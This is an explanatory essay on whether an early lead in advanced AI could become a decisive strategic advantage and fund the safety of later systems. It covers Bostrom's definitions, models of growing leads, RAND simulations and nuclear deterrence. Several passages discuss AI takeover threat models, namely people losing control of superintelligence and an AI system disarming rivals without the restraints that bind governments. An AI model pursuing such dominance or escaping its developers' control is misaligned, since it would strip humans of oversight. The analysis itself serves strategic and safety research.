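# Decisive strategic advantage from early advanced AI, and whether it could pay for the safety of later systems

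## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and how could it pay for safety?

A decisive strategic advantage, or DSA, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Strategists have since taken up the idea, usually with the United States and China as the possible holders. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the American research organisation RAND, warn of an all-out race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do), which they trace to a belief that the first state to reach it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals.

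The same advantage is also used to argue that later systems could be made safer. According to this argument, whoever builds advanced AI first would have less need to hurry, and could use the time, money and machines this frees to make the next systems safe. The argument has several steps, some of which require a DSA while others require only a modest head start.

### What counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". The definition doesn't specify how the holder would dominate the world, and it sets no fixed level of technology. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A fuller version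 of the entry adds that domination may require much more than the power to threaten destruction, since the holder might also have to be safe from later attacks.

A DSA is relative to rivals as well as to dates. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), very advanced AI could plausibly give a DSA over competitors who have only today's systems, but not over competitors who are slightly behind. So whether a system gives a DSA depends on its lead over the next-best system as well as on its own power.

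The distance is hard to measure, but judging by history it is probably large. Mateusz, who analyzed the race for such an advantage at the research group Convergence Analysis, recalls that the United States was stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq by every measure and still failed to install the governments it wanted. A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently turned away every attempt at contact. This is weaker evidence, as Mateusz acknowledges, because industrial countries have little to gain on the island and have never tried very hard. Still, a country could become able to win any war, or to bargain from a much stronger position, and be unable to impose its will without sacrificing more than it was willing to.

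The holder of a DSA might use it to create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. His examples of such an agency include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that people everywhere adopt and enforce on one another. A singleton need not be oppressive, and could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and the first problem on Bostrom's list is the dangerous arms race. He also warns that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, as a bad state does.

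A DSA and a singleton can each exist without the other. A leader could create a singleton by using its technological superiority to stop everyone else from catching up, but it might choose not to. A singleton could also emerge from a slow convergence of values, without anyone ever holding a DSA.

### Having the advantage and using it

The United States may have done that. From 1945 to 1949 it alone had atomic bombs. *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker's article in Dialogue Review based on Bostrom's chapter about DSAs, describes two ways the United States might have turned this monopoly into global rule. It could have attacked the Soviet Union, or threatened to, before the Soviets had a bomb, or it could have built a world government around itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued at times for preventive war. The United States tried a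 gentler approach with the Baruch Plan of 1946. Under the plan, a United Nations agency would have taken control of the weapons, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. The plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the American side could outvote him.

Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, disagreed about whether the monopoly amounted to a DSA. One argued that the United States could have won the world with the few bombs of the first year, if it had used them without scruple and replaced them quickly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing some cities would not have crippled it. The reply is strong for the handful of bombs of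 1945 but gets weaker as the stockpile grows.

Either way, the Americans held back, and Walker, following Bostrom, gives three kinds of reason. People dislike staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Large organisations have to worry about internal factions. And the losses in lives, money and public support would have been enormous. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, quotes President Eisenhower on a war of this kind: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Bostrom worries that an AI system might face none of these restraints. It could be a single agent with no factions, it might accept gambles that a government would refuse, and it might have ways to disarm its opponents without bloodshed.

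Pimpale finds Bostrom's wording too broad to test against particular weapons and proposes a stricter working definition. Under it, an actor has a DSA if it has the unilateral ability, and plausible political will, to stop all other actors from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing. He argues that an actor that can do this permanently will eventually dominate the world. Because the definition requires political will, the same weapon can give a DSA to one actor but not another. For example, a terrorist group might use a germ that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few, but a democratic government would not, so only the terrorists would gain a DSA from it.

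The first half of Pimpale's version is an improvement, because an analyst can check whether a plan would stop rivals from developing stronger technology more easily than whether it would achieve "world domination". The condition about will is awkward for the question of safety, though, because we want to ask whether an actor that already has the power would restrain careless rivals, or put its resources into alignment instead of profit or conquest. Bostrom's version leaves that question open because it separates power from willingness.

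### Who might hold it

Most policy writing is about a state gaining such an advantage. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner foresees a country with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, and expects armies without superintelligence to be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. Policy writers seldom use Bostrom's term. Aschenbrenner refers to "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats both as equivalent to a DSA.

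Yet in the United States, companies build the AI systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about how states competing over powerful AI might reassure one another, focuses on governments partly because the US government may buy strategic capabilities from these companies or become more closely entangled with them. Foreign observers may not distinguish the companies from the government anyway. The paper cites research on Chinese military analysts who saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

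A company that wanted to dominate for itself would first have to overcome its own government. Pimpale expects that it would have to rely on secret capabilities, since a drone swarm hidden in a laboratory is useful only while the state doesn't know about it. A coalition could gain a DSA more easily. His example is an international project modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, with a treaty that harshly punishes any country that defects. The leading members would together hold a DSA, possibly without any fighting.

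The remaining candidate is an AI system itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert opinion into camps, two of which disagree about whether people would stay in control. One camp expects the first builder of superintelligence (AI far better than the brightest people in every field) to dominate everybody else, and assumes that the operators will keep control of it. The other largely agrees about how fast and how powerful the technology will be, but expects people to lose control of it. The safety argument depends on the first camp's assumption, because if the first powerful system escapes its makers, they no longer have an advantage to use. It therefore requires early systems to be controllable enough to leave people in charge, even if the same control methods would fail on stronger systems.

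### Leads, gaps and the price of safety

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom calls this the control problem, and separates it from the political problem of getting the people who command such systems to use them for the common good. He gives two examples of how control might delay a system or slow it down. Developers may have to complete the rest of the system before they can design and test a control method, which could take another six months. Or the safe system may work but run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Such losses of time, money or performance are usually called the safety tax.

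A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current position. A capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do at a given moment. If some measure of capability doubles every T months, a lead of L months gives a gap of a factor of 2^(L/T). With a doubling time of six months, a six-month lead makes the leader's systems twice as capable as the follower's. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable.

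An intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, would shrink the doubling time in this way. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks that a lead of "mere months" could then be the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. But a developer with a lead will not necessarily extend it. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) observes that diffusion and imitation have worn down technological leads in the past, and asks under what conditions AI would break the pattern.

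A developer spends its lead when it slows capability work, or moves staff and computing power from that work to safety, and so lets rivals narrow the gap. For example, if two restaurants are preparing to open on the same street and one is three weeks ahead, its owner can open at once and win the regulars. She can also take two weeks to install sprinklers and train the kitchen staff for fires, and still open first. If she were only four days ahead, the same work would let her competitor open first and win the regulars. In this example, the sprinklers and training are the safety tax, which she covers with time from her lead.

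### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument from an early lead to safe later systems has six premises:

1. Someone gains a lead in advanced AI.
2. The lead grows, or at least lasts, for instance because AI speeds up the leader's research or profits pay for more chips.
3. The lead frees resources that the leader would otherwise need for staying ahead.
4. Those resources can produce alignment, so that more of them makes for safer systems.
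5. The leader chooses to spend them on alignment.
6. The results reach the systems that matter.

Premises three to six may all hold with a lead far short of a DSA. A company six months ahead of its competitors does not dominate them, but it may still be able to delay a release, give its safety researchers more computing power, and apply what it learns to the next model. Bostrom's 2017 paper contains a modest version of the argument and an ambitious one. In the modest version, a frontrunner is far enough ahead to accept a slower but safer system for a while. In the ambitious version, it uses that time to bring about global coordination, perhaps a singleton, that permanently prevents the launch of more efficient but less desirable AI.

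All six premises have to be true, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together about a 26 percent chance. At 90 percent each, the figure is about 53 percent. These are the odds that a lead pays for safety. Later systems could also be safe for other reasons, such as alignment turning out to be easy or governments requiring safety.

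The "resources" in the third premise are money, computing power, AI labour and calendar time. A leader can use money to hire researchers and pay for outside testing, and a company with large profits may be able to do this without slowing down at all. Computing power is scarcer, since a chip running a safety experiment can't be used to train the next model. AI labour means copies of the leader's own systems working on alignment. It could be plentiful, but its value depends on how trustworthy those systems are. Calendar time is the hardest to give up in a race, because others catch up during each month of waiting. These resources are also poor substitutes for one another. If a control method needs six months of testing on the finished system, extra money may not shorten the testing by much.

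Finally, "later systems" can mean the leader's own successors or the systems that other people build. The leader needs nobody's consent to apply its safety methods to its own successors, because it knows their designs and decides when to train them. For systems built elsewhere, the makers must either adopt the leader's methods or stop building. A DSA would make a large difference here, because its holder could shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force, a possibility that Amadori and colleagues describe. A company with a few months' lead can publish its methods, license them or lobby for a law that requires them, but its rivals may still not adopt them.

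## How could an early lead in AI grow into dominance?

Most technological leads fade. The best-known argument for expecting a lead in AI to grow instead is in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom compares the takeoff, the time AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence, with the usual lag between a leading project and its nearest rival.

### Takeoff speed and the usual lag

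If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is several months behind, the leader will finish before anyone else begins. It will then have superintelligence while its rivals have roughly human-level systems, and Bostrom expects that it could disable them at that point. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. All of them will become far more capable, but perhaps none will be far enough ahead to dominate the others. A takeoff of some months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

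To estimate how far leaders are usually ahead, Bostrom lists when countries first acquired strategic technologies such as the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The first two countries were seldom more than a few years apart. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik, and sent Alan Shepard into space three weeks after Yuri Gagarin, though Shepard didn't reach orbit. If gaps between AI projects are similar, one project would probably be alone in front after a takeoff of a few weeks, but probably not after one of ten years. However, these governments spent heavily to catch up with each other, and an AI project might stay ahead for longer if its rivals didn't know they were racing.

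Bostrom also thinks that AI could lengthen the lag. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation that argues against Bostrom, sets out his reasons. Human organisations lose efficiency as they grow, because employees pursue their own interests and messages take longer to pass through the ranks. An AI system whose parts all share one goal would avoid much of this waste, and its parts would have no motive to sell its secrets. Even a rival that could see exactly what the leader was doing would need time to switch to the better approach.

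Wu replies that rivals don't have to steal anything, since they may reach the same result independently, and that a leader can't disable a project it doesn't know about. The leader may also face diminishing returns while others catch up. Wu's best point is that resisting domination is usually easier than achieving it. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first bomb exploded in 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. During such a delay, rivals need only find a countermeasure. How much this protects them depends on how quickly the leader's AI can turn a discovery into working equipment, and the 1940s are a poor guide to that. Nuclear-armed rivals are a separate problem because they already have a powerful countermeasure.

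### What a constant lead is worth

If two developers follow the same path of progress, one four months behind the other, and neither copies the other, the capability gap between them widens as capability takes less time to double.

If AI capability keeps doubling every four months, a developer with a four-month lead has AI twice as capable as its rival's, and one with a twelve-month lead has AI eight times as capable. These ratios stay the same however long the race lasts.

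If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the last, because better AI speeds up the research, the first takes 4 months, the next 3.6, the next 3.24, and so on. These times add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 40 months. When the leader has R months left before that limit, its next doubling takes R/10 months, and a lead of L months gives a capability gap of a factor of ((R + L)/R)^6.6. The exponent is log 2 / log(1/0.9), or about 6.6.

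| Months left before the limit | Time the next doubling takes | Leader's capability, compared with its own start | Gap from a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.6 months | 2x | 2x |
| 20 | 2 months | about 96x | about 3.3x |
| 10 | 1 month | about 9,000x | about 9x |
| 4 | 12 days | about 3.8 million x | about 96x |

The follower is exactly four months behind in every row. Most of the widening happens late, so the gap would look quite ordinary to an observer for more than half of the 40 months.

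No real process could follow the formula to month 40, because doublings would have to take seconds and then no time at all. Real research has to wait for experiments, training runs and chip production, and better methods become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. At some point one of these limits would stop the doubling time from shrinking. Growth would then be steady again, only faster, and the ratio between leader and follower would stop rising. If the doubling time stopped shrinking at one month, the four-month lead would settle at a factor of 16. If it stopped at two months, the lead would settle at a factor of 4. If progress became harder instead, so that each doubling took 10 percent longer than the last, the same lead would be a factor of only about 1.45 after 40 months.

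The case for a widening gap depends on whether AI research speeds itself up, and on how short the doublings get before something stops them. It also assumes that the follower copies nothing, which matters a great deal once progress is spread over many companies.

### Gradual progress and Kokotajlo's mistake

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues by analogy with history that someone could gain a DSA even if no project races ahead on its own. People who doubt that one will race ahead often conclude otherwise. By a soft takeoff, Kokotajlo means roughly a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks that for much of human history, a country 30 years ahead of its rivals in technology could not have conquered them all, but that during and after the Industrial Revolution it plausibly could have. If the lead required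 for a DSA shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, the equivalent lead in a soft takeoff would be 0.3 to 3 years. Companies quite often have leads of that length, so one of them might enter the takeoff with such a lead and keep it for the few years that matter.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a company could gain dominance by hoarding its inventions, because it would give up the money it could earn by selling them. In an economy growing very fast because of AI, rivals that sell and reinvest would soon be able to outspend it. And if computing power matters most, a project with more of it than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, which makes it closer to a coalition of states than to a firm. Kokotajlo replied that wealthy parent companies and investors can fund a project for years without profit, and that a government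 could tax the whole growing economy to pay for one secretive project. A company can also sell the use of a system while keeping its methods secret, as search engines do. This answers part of Christiano's objection, though the company still has to earn as much as rivals that hoard less.

Kokotajlo later found a worse problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A company that has discovered 30 useful ideas nobody else knows is three years ahead if its rivals discover ten a year. If the general pace rises tenfold, to a hundred a year, the same 30 ideas put it about four months ahead, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

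If every project kept all its ideas secret, faster progress would not shorten the leader's lead in time. Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but the car that entered three seconds earlier is still three seconds ahead. Real projects, however, draw on published work. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries that everyone can use, it is as if a strong wind pushed both cars along. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply as the cars speed up.

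The correction removes the main appeal of the original argument. If a company is 3 years ahead when it would need to be 30 years ahead for a decisive advantage, a tenfold speed-up might reduce the lead it needs to 3 years. But the speed-up would also shrink its own lead to about 0.3 years, leaving it no closer than before. Kokotajlo says in his review that keeping a 3-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

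Kokotajlo didn't give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single corporation to gain a DSA. He also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually "win a war handily". Their disagreement had narrowed to companies. Kokotajlo thought a company wouldn't need to defeat a government in war if it could take it over through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery".

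Whether acceleration helps the leader depends on where the research happens. A leader that makes most of its progress itself, and keeps it secret, can stay the same amount of time ahead while the gap in capability widens, as in the table above. If the leader relies mainly on public ideas, acceleration shrinks its lead.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country has far more resources of its own than a company does. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the leading country in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

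Davidson's main argument is that AGI could make growth superexponential, which would widen an early lead. In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, so the ratio between two countries that grow at the same rate stays fixed. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, it stays eight times the size. But AGI would let a country turn output into more labour, by building more chips and robots, and that labour would produce more output. The growth rate itself could then rise as the economy gets larger. Davidson's graphs use the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Under this formula, a country's output becomes infinite at a finite time. A country that starts out twice as large as its rival is three times as large halfway to that limit and eleven times as large at 90 percent of the way. Like the shrinking doublings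 above, the formula can't hold all the way to the limit, but Davidson thinks it plausible that output could eventually double in weeks.

If countries trade freely, the formula applies to trading blocs instead of individual countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would therefore need to start with more than half of world output, or have allies that bring the total above half. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could lift the United States that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. Eight times a quarter is more than the whole, so the estimate makes sense only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to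 8:3, or 73 percent of world output.

No country can make everything it needs, either. Essential steps in making advanced chips take place in several countries, and if America were cut off from the Dutch machine-maker ASML, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If output then doubled every year or faster, the country would soon make up the loss, and merely threatening a break might win it favourable terms.

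He finds it a fairly convincing objection that technology spreads to other countries. They can copy what the leader has to discover, which is how China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. He expects AGI to spread too, partly because its owners would profit from spreading it. An American company with abundant AI labour would want factories, machines and workers to combine it with, and most of these are outside the United States. Its AI systems might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. The US government could forbid companies from selling AI labour abroad, but this would make Americans poorer in the short run and mean overriding companies that compete fiercely for those sales.

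Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine two ways this might happen. The United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, might extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Or a small group might seize control of a government, automate much of it with obedient AI, and pursue dominance for its own sake. Neither scenario clearly supports the argument that an early lead could fund the safety of later systems, since the leader would have to give up income to keep its lead and might have reason to hide its research.

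The members of a bloc would also have to trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can join to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent this, and that a single country needn't worry about it because its government can stop a region from breaking away.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that Davidson overestimates diffusion. Once AI systems do the research, no human employees know the secrets and no human spies can join the team, so leaks should fall sharply. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a sizeable head start and others didn't attack or embargo it. This may be right about research secrets, but competitors could still learn from robots in a German factory by taking them apart. The commenter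 could reply that a fast enough leader would have made those robots obsolete by then.

Davidson also considers a country that gains by taking resources nobody owns yet, such as those in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the rest of the solar system could support a far larger economy than any on Earth. Whether space creates dominance depends largely on whether the race for it is winner-takes-all. A country with 60 percent of world output would become dominant if it could seize more than 90 percent of the resources. If each country got a share in proportion to its economy, space could only make an existing dominance permanent.

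### RAND's model of two rival blocs

Davidson's growth formula treats an economy as a single quantity. In the RAND report, Sytsma splits the gap between two blocs into parts and models how each part feeds the others. He is looking for what he calls a decisive economic advantage (DEA), an economic lead that reinforces itself until no policy open to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. A DEA concerns only resources, and he leaves open whether it would turn into political or military domination.

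In the model each bloc produces a single good with capital and labour, and the labour may be human or AI. The income gap between the blocs is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Each Δ is the leader's value minus the follower's, in logarithms. Income per person is y, capital per person is κ, the quality of the technology is x, and z is deployment, meaning how much extra labour the bloc gets by putting AI to work. The constant α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. For example, suppose the leader's technology is 1.5 times as good and AI gives it twice as much effective labour, for a combined factor of 3. If the two blocs still have equal capital per person, the leader's income per person is 3^0.7 (about 2.2) times the follower's. Once investment has raised the leader's capital to match its higher productivity, its income per person is 3 times the follower's.

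Three equations then describe how the gaps change over time, with a prime mark for the yearly rate of change:

- Technology: Δx′ = φ + λxΔx + βΔz. A gap in deployment widens the gap in technology, at a strength β, because a bloc that runs more AI learns more from it.
- Deployment: Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)⁺. Better technology gets more use, at a strength ρ. The last term applies only when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware (h), and it then pulls deployment back.
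- Hardware: Δh′ = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh. Higher income pays for more chips and data centres, at a strength μ.

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for a set period and then fades. Each λ sets how fast a gap shrinks or grows on its own. A negative λ means that the follower catches up through imitation or investment. At −0.14, for instance, a gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. Only λx can be positive, which means that a gap in technology widens on its own. Sytsma uses this to represent an intelligence explosion.

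He distinguishes four cases, according to whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly and whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. With plentiful hardware and fast capital, the gaps grow if λx is large enough to outweigh λz, or if βρ > λxλz. The second condition describes a flywheel, in which deployment improves the technology and the better technology increases deployment. If both gaps would shrink by a fifth a year on their own and β and ρ are each 0.25, the condition is met, since 0.0625 is greater than 0.04, but the gaps (in logarithms) grow by only about 5 percent a year. With plentiful hardware and slow capital, the conditions are the same, but the effect on income comes later.

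When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as it has chips for. It may still extend its lead by using its higher income to buy more chips, run more AI, learn from it and earn still more. With fast capital, this loop widens the gap if βμ > λx(λh + μ). For example, suppose λx = −0.15, λh = −0.2 and β = 0.5. At μ = 0.05, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.0225, so the lead grows. At μ = 0.04, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.024, so the lead fades. The same loop operates when hardware is scarce and capital is slow, but delays make the exact condition more complicated.

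### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, 500 for every combination of fast or slow capital with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In each run, he drew the other values at random from wide ranges. He counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for all 20 years. At that ratio, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

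The blocs converged in about 21 percent of the runs. In about 28 percent, the gap was self-widening but hadn't reached 100-fold by year 20, and the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. The gap reached 100-fold in the other 2,024 runs, or 51 percent. A longer head start made such gaps more common. With fast capital, their share rose from 46 percent after a 3-month head start to 62 percent after 24 months, while the share of runs that converged hardly changed.

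The 51 percent should not be read as a probability, because it depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. When λx is positive, the technology gap contributes to its own growth, and λx was positive in 1,942 (96 percent) of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap. Sytsma drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had some intelligence explosion built in. Roughly 78 percent of these reached the 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only about 5 percent did, nearly all through the hardware loop and just two through the flywheel alone. If only a quarter of the draws had been positive and these rates had stayed the same, fewer than a quarter of all runs would have reached the 100-fold gap.

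The upper end of the range also depends on guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software progress is currently equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast. He then supposes that half of software progress matters to the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If the leader kept a tenth of the speed-up, the same calculation would give about 0.2. The simulations are therefore better evidence about which mechanisms could produce dominance than about how likely dominance is.

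Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still change the outcome. He took the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap, restarted each from the point where the leader's income first reached five times the follower's, and applied one of two policy packages. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips and its ability to build more hardware. Ecosystem containment uses standards, procurement rules and similar barriers to keep the leader's AI out of allied and third-country markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each package kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

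| What drove the gap, and the package | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Intelligence explosion, containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No explosion, full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| No explosion, containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Acting sooner helped most where the technology gap was self-reinforcing. In those runs, strong denial prevented the extreme gap about 25 percent of the time if it came early, and that share fell quickly with delay. In runs without an explosion, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early start times, so the report's general conclusion that timing matters more than force doesn't hold equally in all cases. That part of the evidence also comes from only about 80 runs.

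The poor results against an intelligence explosion are partly due to how Sytsma set up the test. The medium package lowers λx by 0.04, but λx can be as high as 0.5 in the model, so in most explosive runs the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself. A stronger measure, such as stealing the leader's methods, might do better. However, the test also favors the poorer bloc by assuming that it can restrict its rival's supply of chips with a fifth of the rival's income, which would be realistic only if it controlled an indispensable part of the supply chain.

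Several of the model's other assumptions are convenient. In the model, AI can replace human labour in every task, and the strength of each feedback stays the same for 20 years. Governments and alliances respond only through the two packages. The model doesn't explicitly include trade in goods or AI services between the two blocs, which Davidson thought was the most likely channel for diffusion. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at some very large size instead of growing without limit.

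Sytsma's most important assumption for safety is that there are no alignment failures, misuse or loss of control. Every system does what its operators intend, and the leader never faces a safety tax. A leader that did face one might lose the mechanism that kept it ahead. In the hardware example above, the leader's advantage grew when μ was 0.05 and faded when it was 0.04. At 0.05, moving a fifth of its hardware investment into safety research would turn a lead that grows by itself into one that shrinks.

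## Could an AI leader overcome nuclear-armed rivals?

Sytsma left open whether a bloc a hundred times richer than its rival could make the rival obey. North Korea's example suggests that it might not. The American economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and about 15 times Russia's, yet the United States struggles to get its way with either country. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a translation of their Foreign Affairs article, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) attribute this largely to the two countries' nuclear weapons.

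A weaker country is protected if it has a second-strike capability, meaning it could suffer a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that once two states can both retaliate, their disputes depend less on which is stronger than on which cares more about the issue and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. The stronger state can still pressure its rival, but its leverage shrinks as its demands come closer to threatening the rival's territory or the survival of its government. Dominating the world would require demands of that kind, and a rival with a working second strike could refuse them. An AI leader might therefore be far richer and better armed than anyone else and still not have a DSA.

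People on both sides of the debate accept this test. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes a race to superintelligence, argues that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, predicts that automated military research could put the United States years or even centuries ahead of its rivals, but agrees that the country would still have to overcome the strongest deterrents those rivals could build.

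### Three ways for deterrence to fail

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale lists three conditions for deterrence. The rival's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons must survive an attack, and the retaliation must do harm that the attacker cares about. Deterrence fails if any one of these is missing, for example if everyone knows the rival's leader is a pacifist. An attacker could also remove a condition by killing the leaders before they gave the order, destroying all the weapons, or limiting the harm with missile defences or shelters for its whole population.

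Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be enough to overcome nuclear-armed rivals. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls the advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and expects that the leader could destroy a rival's military power without heavy casualties of its own. In *Situational Awareness*, he compares a lead of one to three years with the advantage that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. He argues mainly from speed, asking readers to imagine the military progress of the twentieth century, from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft, happening in less than ten years. He also foresees robot factories that could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

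The Gulf War is a poor guide to whether an AI leader could overcome nuclear-armed rivals, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. It shows how badly one army can outclass another, but the US army outclasses North Korea's just as badly today, and North Korea has nuclear weapons.

### Finding every weapon

Britain's nuclear force relies entirely on submarines, while Russia and China also have missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI would probably help most in finding these weapons by analyzing data that states already collect. American satellites and listening stations probably gather more data than analysts can read, and AI could use it to narrow the search for mobile launchers. At sea, it could combine faint traces of submarines from many kinds of sensor.

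AI might also lead to better sensors. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, and the technology for finding that submarine would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected it to face at the end of its service life. This is a thought experiment, and they acknowledge deep uncertainty about whether AI will speed up science that much.

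The obstacles to destroying a rival's nuclear forces are mostly physical. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. On land, Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a launcher may move before its location reaches a weapon and the weapon arrives. He adds that watching the oceans would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. Defenders can also use cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the leader's, such as nets over roads and decoy vehicles.

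These defences haven't always worked equally well. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than people commonly acknowledge, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But even then the Navy could not have found them all at once, as a disarming attack requires.

Destroying all of a rival's nuclear launchers would require near-perfect reliability. Suppose the rival has 300 launchers and an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and on average three survive. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98 percent chance against each. Real failures also wouldn't be independent. If the AI made a systematic mistake about decoys, dozens of launchers might survive together.

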